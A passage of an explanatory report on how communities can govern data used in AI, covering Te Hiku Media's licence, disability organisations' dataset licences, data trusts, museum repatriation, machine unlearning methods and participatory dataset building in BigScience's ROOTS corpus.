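Te Hiku gathered this speech under a Kaitiakitanga licence, which it wrote. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. It promises to manage them according to Māori custom and to respect the people they came from. Any benefit from the data must go back to its source and to Te Hiku's work on the language.

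Lionbridge, an American firm that supplied language data to technology companies, offered to pay for Māori speech, but Te Hiku turned it down. Te Hiku has also declined to release its data openly. It accepts that open-source technology is important, but argues that colonisation has left most Indigenous people without the resources to benefit from it. It says that releasing the data anyway would let Māori be "colonised digitally".

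Outsiders can still use some of Te Hiku's tools. They send audio to its system over the internet and get text back, without receiving Te Hiku's recordings or model. Before they can connect their own software, they must sign a binding agreement not to use the system for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building collections of Māori text. Te Hiku Media bans similar uses of its transcription website, Kaituhi. Without this ban, a company could feed in thousands of hours of Māori radio, collect the transcripts and train a competing model on them. People who upload their own recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings.

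Practical security matters as much as the wording of the terms. In his 2022 talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona named collaborators' passwords as a weak point and called for a second login check. He also said that nobody can talk about data sovereignty without respecting users' privacy.

Te Hiku Media kept its recordings closed, but other people still built Māori speech recognition. OpenAI trained its Whisper system on audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours that it had classified as Māori. Te Hiku tested Whisper and published a critique, calling the system "another case study in Colonisation" in the title. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* recommends the critique to readers. Te Hiku's terms could apply only to the recordings it held, not to the Māori that other people broadcast and post online.

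Te Hiku was still using its licence in 2026. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that the system is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. Papa Reo, the larger project behind these tools, may soon need new money. Its government grant runs for seven years from 2020, according to a release carried by RNZ, the national broadcaster.

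Others in New Zealand have taken up the approach. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's, arguing that discussions of Māori data have relied too much on European ideas of property. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist, built a synthetic voice from recordings of a speaker named Katipa and is discussing with her three tribes how they could become its guardians in place of his university. A local company donated a year's hosting and computing power. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a new network, independent of government sites, on which Māori organisations can store their own data.

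Te Hiku had unusual advantages. It already owned an archive, employed engineers and answered to five tribes with established ways of making decisions. It also had public funding, so it could afford to refuse a buyer.

### How three disability organisations wrote their licences

The organisations that made the Community Libraries were less free to refuse, because their contracts already required open release. Choksi and colleagues helped them decide what conditions to attach.

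The researchers first interviewed each project lead for 90 minutes about how the organisation made decisions and handled members' information. All three organisations had written rules, but past trouble and personal relationships influenced what they did at least as much. A contractor had once approached families of the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation without going through its staff, which confused parents. The organisation responded with compulsory training on the rights of children and disabled people. The Kenyan short-stature organisation usually asked for consent in large WhatsApp groups, where members could see one another's replies. This suited its open culture, though some people may find it harder to say no in front of a group.

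The board of the American dwarfism organisation voted on big decisions. But the committee that ran the annual conference had moved members' registration data to a website the board couldn't access, and the board was struggling to regain control of the data. The organisation had also learned to be careful about speaking for everyone. Its public support for Black Lives Matter led to complaints between members and probation for some, and a few could only return five years later.

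These accounts suggest that members of a community do not always agree on the terms for using their data. The organisation that signs a licence may not fully control its own members' data.

Next, the three leads attended a 90-minute online class on copyright and licensing. They wrote rules for borrowing from their dataset as if it were a library, listed ways strangers might reuse the pictures, and debated which uses to allow. Each lead then spent an hour with a researcher completing a worksheet.

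The worksheet offered two standard Creative Commons texts as a base. CC0 gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so anyone can do anything with the pictures. CC BY-SA lets people copy, change and sell the pictures if they give credit and release any adapted version on the same terms. The lead then added clauses on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses, sharing and community values.

All three chose CC BY-SA because they associated credit and sharing alike with community ownership. Their added clauses differed a great deal:

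| | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses they welcomed | Research, training and testing AI, accessibility, socially beneficial products | Media, research, education and AI development; perhaps commercial use | Fair inclusion of people with dwarfism in pictures of disability and diversity |
| Uses they prohibited | Any remixing or modification; surveillance, pornography and defamation | Surveillance, discriminatory profiling, re-identification and stigmatising content | Use in media, by for-profit organisations, or in pharmaceuticals or entertainment |
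| Main worry | Strangers turning pictures of children into jokes | Reuse that goes against the community's values | Pictures that present dwarfism as a defect or a comic act |

The American clauses address concerns so specific to the organisation's members that a standard form would be unlikely to include them. The organisation had long refused to help market drugs that treat dwarfism as something to correct, and it states in its licence that members "do not wish to be altered or changed". It also rules out certain entertainments, including wrestling, circus acts and costumed characters.

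The leads found the legal terms hard. The vision-impairment lead struggled to distinguish copying, sharing, remixing and modifying until the researcher gave examples, and the American lead worried about misleading members. All three agreed afterwards that they understood data governance better, though they were reporting to the people who had taught them.

Some of the clauses may work against the project's purpose. Most leading image generators come from for-profit companies, so the American licence, read literally, would keep its photographs from the developers whose generated images most need improving. The vision-impairment organisation allowed AI training but banned modification, although developers routinely crop and resize pictures before training on them. The organisation's lead had feared that broad categories would allow harmful uses or exclude good ones.

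### Added clauses and Creative Commons' own rules

According to the worksheet, the leads could adapt Creative Commons licences to their values, using the standard text as a "legal backbone" for their own clauses. Creative Commons, however, lets people write a modified licence only if they don't call it a Creative Commons licence or use the organisation's logos with it. CC BY-SA explicitly permits changes and commercial use, so a ban on remixing or on use by for-profit organisations removes a permission that the standard text grants.

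Adding prohibitions to a standard licence can also create legal problems. Suppose the American organisation posts its photographs under the heading "CC BY-SA" with its prohibitions underneath. A drug company could argue that the standard licence gave it permission, because that text treats any other arrangement about the material as separate. Someone who wanted to combine the photographs with pictures from Wikipedia would have to release the adaptation under both CC BY-SA and the organisation's stricter terms, and could not satisfy both. Adding prohibitions to CC0 would make even less sense, since the organisation would have given up the rights it needed to enforce them.

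The organisations could avoid most of this by giving their licence its own name and writing out all its terms. They could instead choose a standard licence closer to what they want, such as CC BY-NC-ND, which requires credit, rules out commercial use and forbids sharing modified versions. They could also state their values as a request in the document that accompanies the dataset. However, a custom licence is less familiar to users, and the standard one has no clause about circuses.

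Creative Commons licences deal mainly with copyright, which initially belongs to whoever took the photograph. The organisations therefore need permission from members who donated pictures. The people in the pictures may have separate rights under privacy law, which still apply after a photographer has agreed to share. The children in the Kenyan library might get more protection from the country's Data Protection Act than from any licence.

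### Trusts and cooperatives

A licence fixes the terms in advance. In a data trust, contributors give control of their data, or of their rights in it, to a trustee, who keeps making decisions about how the data is used and must act in their interests. In a data cooperative, the contributors are members and decide together, usually by voting.

One member of a choir can't license her part of a recording without affecting everyone else's, which is why people might want to make decisions about such data collectively. For *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at London's Serpentine gallery in October 2024, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded fifteen choirs from around the UK singing from it. They trained AI models on the recordings to produce new choral music. The gallery used the dataset for an experiment with a data trust, meant to give the singers a collective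 say in how the recordings were used later.

If a record company wanted the choral dataset under individual consent, it would have to trace and persuade every singer. With a trust, the company would approach the trustee, who could refuse or negotiate a fee. A cooperative would put the offer to the singers, which would give them more direct control but require them to keep attending meetings long after the concert. Tattle's contributors might well prefer a trustee, since most of them left licensing to the project's leaders.

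The choirs already existed and knew the purpose of the project they sang for, so the experiment began in favourable conditions. It would be a harder test if a trustee had to turn down a large offer, or if the choirs disagreed about one.

Choksi and colleagues also note that people can't currently transfer some of their rights under European data protection law, including the right to have data erased, to a trustee. They cite research from South Africa, where communities often rely on customary procedures because the official data protection authorities are short of resources. A formal trust there might give more power to those who could afford lawyers. The disability organisations also had little money or legal expertise, so the researchers started with a licence.

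### Shared data commons

Several large institutions are now promoting a third arrangement, the data commons, in which a community sets shared rules for managing and using its data and for returning the benefits to its members. In June 2026, the GovLab, a research centre on the use of data in government, announced a programme with Microsoft and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency (*New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*). An earlier competition had drawn more than 175 entries, and many promising ones needed help to become workable.

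The new programme planned to choose five or six teams. Applications had to be Indigenous-led, and Indigenous experts and leaders would judge them, partly on how well they served their communities. The teams would get six months of workshops and mentoring and then present their plans to possible funders.

The GovLab says the programme aims to prepare proposals, not to create the commons. This could still be valuable, since Te Hiku needed years of funding and technical help. But the programme gives communities no new power over data that developers already hold. One of its sponsors is also a large AI developer, so teams seeking funding may hesitate to propose rules that would exclude such companies.

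*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) describes a much bigger effort that began in September. Sixty organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, had joined to bring AI to speakers of under-represented languages. The Gates Foundation hopes to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. One member, the Mozilla Data Collective, runs a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms.

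The coalition's joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, commits its members to gather data with consent and to make "non-proprietary data open to every builder". Te Hiku argued that this kind of openness favours the builders who already have the most. The coalition can reply, with good reason, that speakers of a language with no well-funded broadcaster may get no useful tools unless outsiders can build them. A mistranslated medical message can do harm, and the foundation gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi whose words for "my water has broken" could be translated as "thrown away water". How far communities can keep data out of the open pool will depend on what counts as "non-proprietary", and the coalition was still settling its governance when it launched.

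### When a developer ignores the terms

AI companies already copy museums' websites without asking. *Sector warned of 'acute threat' posed by AI scraping bots* (Museums Journal, 2026) describes University of Edinburgh research into the automated programs, or bots, that they use to do this. Bot traffic has grown enormously since 2022. It overloads museums' servers and takes up staff time, and the researchers consider this unsustainable.

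A museum that put its collection online for the public now also pays when companies download it in bulk. The museum can post a file to ask bots to stay away, but bots can ignore it. It can also block heavy users or require a login, but this could keep out teachers and researchers too.

All three disability leads questioned how their licences would be enforced. The vision-impairment lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions" and who would check that people kept to them. The researcher said that users of Hugging Face, the site where the organisations might post their data, were familiar with licences, which somewhat reassured the American lead. But people who are familiar with licences may still ignore them, and the study did not follow what happened to the datasets after release.

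Suppose a company trains an image generator on the American library and sells it to a maker of wrestling advertisements. The organisation first has to find out, which is hard because developers seldom publish a full list of their training pictures and a generated wrestler won't look like any one photograph. If the organisation gets proof, it needs to show that it holds the copyright or can act for the photographers who do, and then find a lawyer, possibly in another country.

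Courts have enforced free licences. In 2008 a US appeals court held that a person who ignored the conditions on free model-railway software could be liable for copyright infringement. So the organisation's terms may be enforceable even if the dataset is free.

The developer's best defence is that it never needed a licence. Copyright law allows some uses without permission, and a licence can't restrict people who don't depend on it. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training Anthropic's models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training without permission would often be unlawful. Neither ruling binds other courts. People who post their library openly may be in a weak position, because the developer can say that it obtained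 its copy lawfully.

European Union law gives rights holders a somewhat better tool, because they can reserve the right to mine their works. Without a reservation, commercial developers may generally mine any work they can lawfully access. For material online, the reservation must be machine-readable, so an organisation should add one to its dataset instead of relying on a statement of its values. The reservation doesn't bind research organisations mining for scientific purposes.

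A signed agreement avoids part of this uncertainty. If a company breaks its contract with Te Hiku, Te Hiku knows who signed and what they promised, and it can cut off their access. The disability organisations could get some of the same protection by using Hugging Face's option to make people identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading. That would deter careless users and leave a record of who downloaded the pictures. It would do much less to stop someone who lied about their plans or got a copy from somebody else.

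Public terms still influence developers with a reputation to protect, and they give a platform grounds to take down a misused copy. They also let a community show that it objected from the start. But even an organisation that wins in court may get only money, because removing a photograph's influence from a model already trained on it is a separate technical problem.

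## Correcting and withdrawing data after release

People sometimes regret sharing material and ask for it to be withdrawn. A woman of 25 may not want strangers to see a photograph of her as a schoolgirl, and a family may decide that a recorded song was never meant for outsiders. A museum can usually act on such a request because it knows where the object is. A dataset maker can delete its own copy, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or easily undo what a model has learned from them.

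### What a museum can change

A museum that receives a complaint about an object can rewrite the label, restrict who sees the object, remove it from the collection or return it. The Rijksmuseum rewrote the label for its portrait of Isabella. Harvard Magazine's *Peabody Museum Removes Native American Funerary Objects* (2024) reports that Harvard's Peabody Museum has restricted who sees some cultural items by taking them off display when tribes asked.

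All four responses depend on ordinary record-keeping. Under Spectrum, the collections standard used by British museums, each object has its own number. Its record should also include a short description or picture, its current location and where it came from (Collections Trust, *Cataloguing*, 2017). Collections Trust's *Location and movement control* (2017) requires a policy on recording where objects are, and museums must meet this standard to gain official accreditation. If someone asks about a particular drum, staff can use its number to look up where it is.

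### The return of the Ni'isjoohl pole

In the 1860s Joanna Moody, a matriarch of the Nisga'a Nation in what is now British Columbia, had a memorial pole carved for Ts'awit, a warrior who was next in line to be chief. The anthropologist Marius Barbeau took it in the late 1920s for what is now the National Museum of Scotland. Amy Parent, a descendant of Moody's, led the campaign for its return. She and John Giblin, who works for the museum, describe the return in *The Rematriation of the House of Ni'isjoohl Memorial Pole*. They report that the museum's records suggest Barbeau paid 600 Canadian dollars for the pole, while Nisga'a oral histories record that he stole it when the villagers were away fishing.

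A Nisga'a delegation visited Edinburgh in August 2022 and demanded the pole's return. The delegation rejected the museum's procedure for such requests because the procedure treated the pole as property. "Sacred belongings are not museum 'objects' that can be owned," they told staff. The two sides agreed that the museum would process the delegation's testimony as a request and answer within three months, without the delegation having to accept the procedure.

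The procedure called for a written request from a national body with a national government's support. The museum accepted oral testimony instead, and its lawyers advised that the Nisga'a are a self-determining nation within Canada. By December 2022 the trustees had agreed to the return and the Scottish government had approved it.

The 37-foot pole flew to Canada in September 2023 and now stands in the Nisga'a Museum. The Scottish government paid £300,000 just to move it from the building to a British airbase. National Museums Scotland's *Nisg̱a'a pole returns to the Nass Valley after 94 years* (2023) describes the return as the first of its type by a UK national institution. The delegation still criticised the procedure, which gave them no say between making their demand and hearing the decision.

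The pole could be returned to the Nisga'a because there was only one original and everyone knew where it was. The return gave them control of the pole, but not of the photographs that visitors had taken since 1930.

Returns are still uncommon. Restitution Matters' *Trends and patterns in UK cultural repatriation practices (2010–2022)* describes a database of 491 items that UK institutions returned to seven countries. According to the Museums Association's *Almost 500 items repatriated by UK institutions between 2010 and 2022* (2026), the Natural History Museum accounted for 59 per cent of these items. The International Bar Association's *Restitution in the UK* explains that laws such as the British Museum Act 1963 prohibit many national museums from giving up objects.

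American law instead requires some returns. Curators at the Speed Art Museum in Kentucky contacted tribal representatives in 2023, and a site visit the next year identified 24 of nearly 100 possible objects as eligible for return, as Hyperallergic's *Speed Art Museum Returns 24 Native Artifacts to Oklahoma Tribes* reports. Museums are therefore physically able to return most objects, and the obstacles are mainly legal and political. Dataset makers, by contrast, are often free to withdraw data but cannot get it back.

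### Copies that outlast a dataset

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, trace how personal information spreads from a website to a web archive, a table of image links and captions, a downloaded dataset, and finally a model. They studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions that people had downloaded over 2.2 million times. Its makers distribute only the table, so each user's computer fetches the images from the original websites.

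If a school takes a pupil's photograph off its website, people who later download the images linked in CommonPool will find a dead link. Those who downloaded the photograph earlier will still have it. The pupil also might not know whom to ask to delete it. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a similar collection, one of its makers replied that the website hosting them was responsible because LAION was "not hosting any of these images".

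LAION took its whole collection offline in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained links to child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing the collection with digital fingerprints of known illegal material, so nobody had to open the pictures. But developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of the original collection before LAION withdrew it.

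Withdrawn datasets have stayed in use for years. DukeMTMC was surveillance video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, used without the consent of the people in it. Its makers withdrew it in June 2019, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that people could still download it and versions derived from it. MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, remained on a file-sharing site after its withdrawal, according to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites research that found published papers had used these two datasets and Tiny Images hundreds of times in the months after their retraction.

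Withdrawal may still reduce use over time. Earlier researchers had found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. The two searches may not have been equally thorough, and neither could detect use inside companies. A clear notice of withdrawal probably helps too, because researchers may not otherwise know to avoid the dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends putting the notice where people used to find the data.

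Dataset makers have no equivalent of a museum's location record. Those interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said they could not track who used their data. They often relied on academic citations, but a paper may cite a dataset only to discuss the idea behind it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) could link only 68 of the 2,406 datasets it examined to a source dataset or a derived one.

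### Corrections that don't reach the copies

A community may want to correct a caption instead of withdrawing a picture. This should be easier, since nobody has to give anything up, but corrections, like withdrawals, tend to change only the publisher's copy.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether official corrections to European Union laws had reached a public dataset of legal texts. Of 2,082 testable errors, 1,989 (95.5 per cent) remained. The dataset's French text of one directive, for example, still required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, rather than the corrected two. Gracia also estimated that a collection of scientific papers used for training contained about 12,200 retracted ones, and that 79 per cent of these had no notice of the retraction anywhere in the collection.

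An AI model made nearly all the study's judgements, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. But the main finding is unsurprising, because the EU publishes each correction as a separate document and the dataset's makers had collected only the original laws. If a dataset can miss official corrections with public reference numbers, it will probably also miss a community's revised caption.

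In one of Gracia's tests, five language models saw the original and corrected passages side by side and had to choose the one that applied. They chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, but 93 per cent when each passage carried its date and a label marking the correction. The labels were in the question, so the test doesn't show whether similar labels in training data would work. Still, a dataset maker could easily give every item a permanent number, a version date and a link to any correction, which would at least let developers find out what had changed.

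### What it means for a model to forget

Deleting a photograph from a dataset doesn't remove it from a model, because the model usually has no separate copy to delete. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time. Each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of one photograph becomes mixed with those of the photographs that followed it.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that effect without retraining the whole model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give a strict definition. Let *D* be the data that may stay and *u* the item to remove. Training involves chance, for instance in the order in which a model receives its examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares the whole range of possible results:

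distribution of models(train on *D* and *u*, then unlearn *u*) = distribution of models(train on *D* alone)

Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical, which means the developer would have been just as likely to get the same model without ever having the photograph. Approximate unlearning aims to come close to this result by adjusting the finished model.

Exact unlearning is defined by how the developer produced the model, and nobody can confirm it from the weights alone, because two models that learned from the same data can still differ by chance. A community that asks for exact unlearning therefore needs evidence of what the developer did, such as training records or an independent audit.

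### Retraining in shards

Retraining from scratch without the item is the simplest exact method, but it is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost by limiting how much of the system each item could affect:

1. Divide the training data into separate groups, or shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Divide each shard into slices.
3. Train a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving the model before each new slice.
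4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To remove an item, delete it from its slice, go back to the version saved just before that slice, and retrain from there.

Suppose a developer spends £1,000 training an image classifier on 10,000 photographs. The developer splits the photographs into ten shards of 1,000, with training on each shard costing £100, and divides each shard into four slices, adding one at each training stage for £25. If someone withdraws a photograph from the third slice of one shard, the developer repeats only that shard's third and fourth stages, which costs £50 instead of £1,000.

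The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten people each withdraw a photograph, the photographs will fall in six or seven shards on average, and retraining those shards from the start would cost about £650. If a community organisation withdraws 400 photographs scattered at random, the withdrawal will almost certainly affect every shard, and retraining will cost close to the full £1,000.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. Putting the organisation's 400 photographs in one shard would limit the cost to £100, but only one of the ten models would have learned from them, and the other nine could outvote it. Grouping a community's data this way makes it easiest to withdraw but could also give it the least influence.

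Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On the harder ImageNet task, removal was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about two points.

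Full retraining may be practical for small models. Each Community Scorer took less than three and a half hours to train. If a member withdrew a photograph, the researchers could delete the prompt written from it and the images and ratings based on that prompt, then retrain the scorer the same day. This would remove the photograph's influence from the fine-tuning, but not anything that Phi-4, the underlying model, might have learned from a copy on the web.

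### How well approximate methods work

Exact methods don't scale to training large language models, as *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) notes, so most research on these models is about approximate methods. A common approach is to train the finished model to predict the unwanted text less well while keeping its performance on other text. Researchers then usually test the model with questions about the removed material.

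A model can pass this test and still contain the information. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of forgetting. At the first, the model stops producing the information but may still hold it in its weights. At the second, the information is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable. At the third, nothing attributable to the removed data remains in the model's answers or internal workings. The survey places most methods of the kind described above at the first level.

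Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, but this can undo unlearning. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.5 either way. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9 per cent of weights had the same value after severe rounding, with or without standard unlearning. In some settings, more than 80 per cent of the "forgotten" knowledge came back. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) likewise describes many methods as vulnerable to compression.

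A little further training can also restore removed knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* cites research in which a few rounds of fine-tuning did so, and it examines eight published removal methods for problems hidden by their apparent success. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes three checks for models that handle both pictures and text: compressing the model, retraining it on related facts, and looking for traces of the removed material in its internal activity.

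Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books before and after compression. For the removed news articles, the score for reproducing them word for word rose from about 1 to 6, which is still low, but the score for recalling their content rose from about 19 to 29. Neither score rose for the books. *QUAIL* also proposes a method that leaves much less for compression to restore.

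These scores are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison, because a model never trained on an article might have learned the same facts from other sources. The results are good enough to make approximate unlearning useful for tasks such as stopping a chatbot from revealing someone's address to ordinary users. But they don't justify telling a community that its data is gone, particularly if the developer has published the weights, which anyone can then compress or retrain.

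### Models with removable parts

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by planning for withdrawal before training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model in which each data owner's contribution stays in its own module.

The developers first train a general model on public text and send a copy to each data owner. The owner adds a new module and trains it on their own data while the public part stays frozen. They send back the module without sharing the data. A component called the router then decides how much each module contributes to processing a piece of text. If *x* is the model's internal representation of the text, the output is

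*y* = *w*₁*M*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*M*₂(*x*) + …

where *M*₁(*x*) is the first module's result and *w*₁ is the weight the router gives it. If a newspaper withdraws, the developers delete its module and the matching part of the router. The public part never learned from the newspaper's data, so it needs no repair.

Shi and colleagues tested this by removing a module trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, while its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

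Keeping the data separate lowers performance somewhat. With public text and three specialist collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across a set of tests. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, though it needed about twice as much computing power to train, and one trained only on public text scored 36.9. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. A version with three modules needed 2.5 times as much to produce an answer as an ordinary model of similar design.

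The separation is incomplete in the best-performing version, because the developers finish by adjusting the whole router on public texts that resemble each owner's data. To remove every trace of an owner's data, they would have to repeat this step without the texts chosen to match it.

A module can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents to see whether it could complete them almost word for word. It did so for 0.7 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model not trained on the mathematical data. The researchers recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive material.

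The module is a file that people can copy. A company that runs the model on its own computers can delete a module for all its users, but if it has published the model, earlier downloads will still include that module. The public part may also contain much information about a community from other sources, and removing the community's own module could leave the model relying on stereotypes from the web.

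Few communities could use FlexOlmo as it stands. Each owner's module was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas Te Hiku's 300 hours of speech would come to roughly three million words. A community would need something smaller, such as an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to an existing model. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that used adapters to let data owners opt out.

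### What a project can promise contributors

A dataset project can offer less with each stage, and its consent form should explain this before anyone contributes:

| Stage | What the project can promise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | To delete the item and everything made from it | A list of every copy, including those held by annotators and in backups |
| After open release | To remove the item from the official version and announce the change | Permanent item numbers and a visible notice |
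| After release to approved users | Also to tell every user to delete the item | Signed agreements and up-to-date contact details |
| After training its own model | To retrain without the item, or remove its module, by a stated date | The original data, a budget and a design that allows removal |
| After someone else trains a model | To pass on the request | A contract, if the developer is to be obliged to act |

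The safest time to withdraw data is before release, so a project could show contributors the finished dataset and give them a few weeks to change their minds. It could also keep the data on its own computers and let approved researchers work with it there. Museum Rotterdam similarly left the minivan with its owner, which avoided any future dispute over returning it.

After an open release, a project should not promise to "delete your data", because it can delete only its own copy. When it announces that an item has been withdrawn, it should identify the item by number, since describing or showing the picture would draw attention to it. Even a user who tries to delete the item may miss a copy that someone has cropped or renamed. A project can use its licence to require users to delete withdrawn items, but this requirement would be as hard to enforce as the other terms.

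Projects also need to decide who can ask for a withdrawal. Most removal forms are designed for one person to ask about their own information, which doesn't suit a family's recordings or a ceremony that belongs to a whole community. National Museums Scotland solved a similar problem with its procedure by accepting spoken evidence and recognising the Nisga'a Nation's own government. A dataset project could agree with the community at the start who may speak for it, what counts as a request and how soon the project must answer.

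## Participation in datasets for large general-purpose models

Each of the three disability organisations took about three months to choose 400 photographs. A developer building a dataset of one billion images this way would need 2.5 million Community Libraries. At roughly 40 working days per library, the project leads would need 100 million working days, or about 450,000 years of full-time work. CommonPool, with its 12.8 billion images, would need 32 million libraries.

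Text datasets can also be too large for one person to read. ROOTS, built by the BigScience workshop, holds 1.6 terabytes of text. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take around 2,000 years.

These datasets are too large for anyone to choose every item by hand. Developers of large models instead pick sources, set filters and respond to complaints. Communities could take part in these decisions, each of which can affect millions of items.

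### Choosing rules instead of items

People can check a rule by looking at a random sample of what it affects. Suppose a filter has removed 50 million Swahili pages, and a group of Swahili speakers wants to know what share should have been kept. If the group judges 400 of the removed pages, drawn at random, its estimate will usually fall within five percentage points of the true share. This margin depends on how many pages the group judges and hardly at all on how many the filter removed, so a group that can fill one Community Library could, with the same effort, audit a filter of any size.

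However, the developer would first have to find the community's pages and sample from those. If a community wrote one in every 10,000 of the removed pages, a random sample of 400 would probably contain none of them. Finding the pages is fairly easy when a community has its own language, but much harder when its members write in the same languages as everyone else, as blind people and people with dwarfism do.

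A bad rule can also spoil every picture it is applied to, whereas a curator who misjudges a single picture spoils only that one. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025), in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, recall that Google tried to make its Gemini image generator show more diverse people, but it then produced racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany's Wehrmacht. A community that helps set a rule therefore needs to see what the rule does and be able to change it.

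### How BigScience built ROOTS

BigScience, a year-long workshop that began in May 2021, tested this kind of participation on a large scale. It trained BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants assembled BLOOM's training data in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The participants' own languages largely determined which ones the dataset covered.

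The organisers asked people to nominate sources rather than individual texts. At hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, Machine Learning Tokyo and LatinX in AI, participants added 252 sources in their languages to a shared catalogue and documented them. Participants also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range of the data. The organisers combined these with the home pages of sources in the catalogue and removed duplicates, which left 614 sites. They looked the sites up in existing copies of the web, extracted text from 539, and dropped many that had little usable text left after cleaning.

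Participants selected and documented the sources for 62 per cent of the finished dataset. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages. BigScience used OSCAR partly because the project otherwise had about a third less data than it needed to make the best use of its computing budget. It also wanted a model that researchers could fairly compare with earlier ones, which had relied heavily on web pages.

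Native speakers decided how strictly to filter OSCAR in each of 13 languages, using a tool that showed which documents a given threshold would remove. The organisers also asked them to list words typical of pornographic spam, rather than sexual words in general, and to leave out doubtful cases. This should have avoided some of the damage that C4's word list did to pages about sexual minorities. The resulting filters removed 5.2 per cent of the Basque documents and 48.8 per cent of the Bengali ones. Such a large difference suggests that one setting for all languages would have suited some of them badly, though it doesn't prove that either setting was right.

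The team also found a mistake by looking at examples in the tool. They had written a function to delete lines that recurred across a website, assuming these were menus or advertisements. The function deleted large parts of news articles too, because some articles appeared at several addresses. The team fixed this by removing duplicate addresses before running the function.

Participation had much less effect on the amount of text in each language. English makes up 30 per cent of ROOTS, while African languages other than Arabic account for 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.03 per cent of the human-language text. Masakhane's members could nominate African sources only if someone had already digitised them. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on medium-sized and large digital sources still over-represents "privileged voices and language varieties".

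The participants were also mostly researchers, and few of them had written the texts they selected. A Bengali-speaking engineer may know which pages are spam, but has no mandate from the people who wrote the other pages. Laurençon and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to identify who wrote each crawled page and ask for their consent. ROOTS is therefore good evidence that a project can share decisions about sources and filters among hundreds of people, but weaker evidence that the people a dataset describes can make those decisions. BigScience did not train a second model on data chosen without participants, so nobody knows how much their choices improved BLOOM.

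Few later projects could afford to repeat BigScience's experiment. It trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using computing time granted by the state. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some training runs now cost more than a billion dollars and argues that no community-based process can realistically overcome such barriers, though public money was once enough to train BLOOM. More recent work, including FlexOlmo's removable modules and the language coalition led by the Gates Foundation, has focused on contributing data to models that others can pay to train.

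### Is scale itself the obstacle?

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, identify three differences between commercial AI and participatory projects. Companies develop a system centrally, while participatory work happens in many places. Companies deal with a public they can count and sample, while communities decide for themselves who belongs. Companies tend to value public input as a means to a better product, while participatory projects also value it for its own sake.

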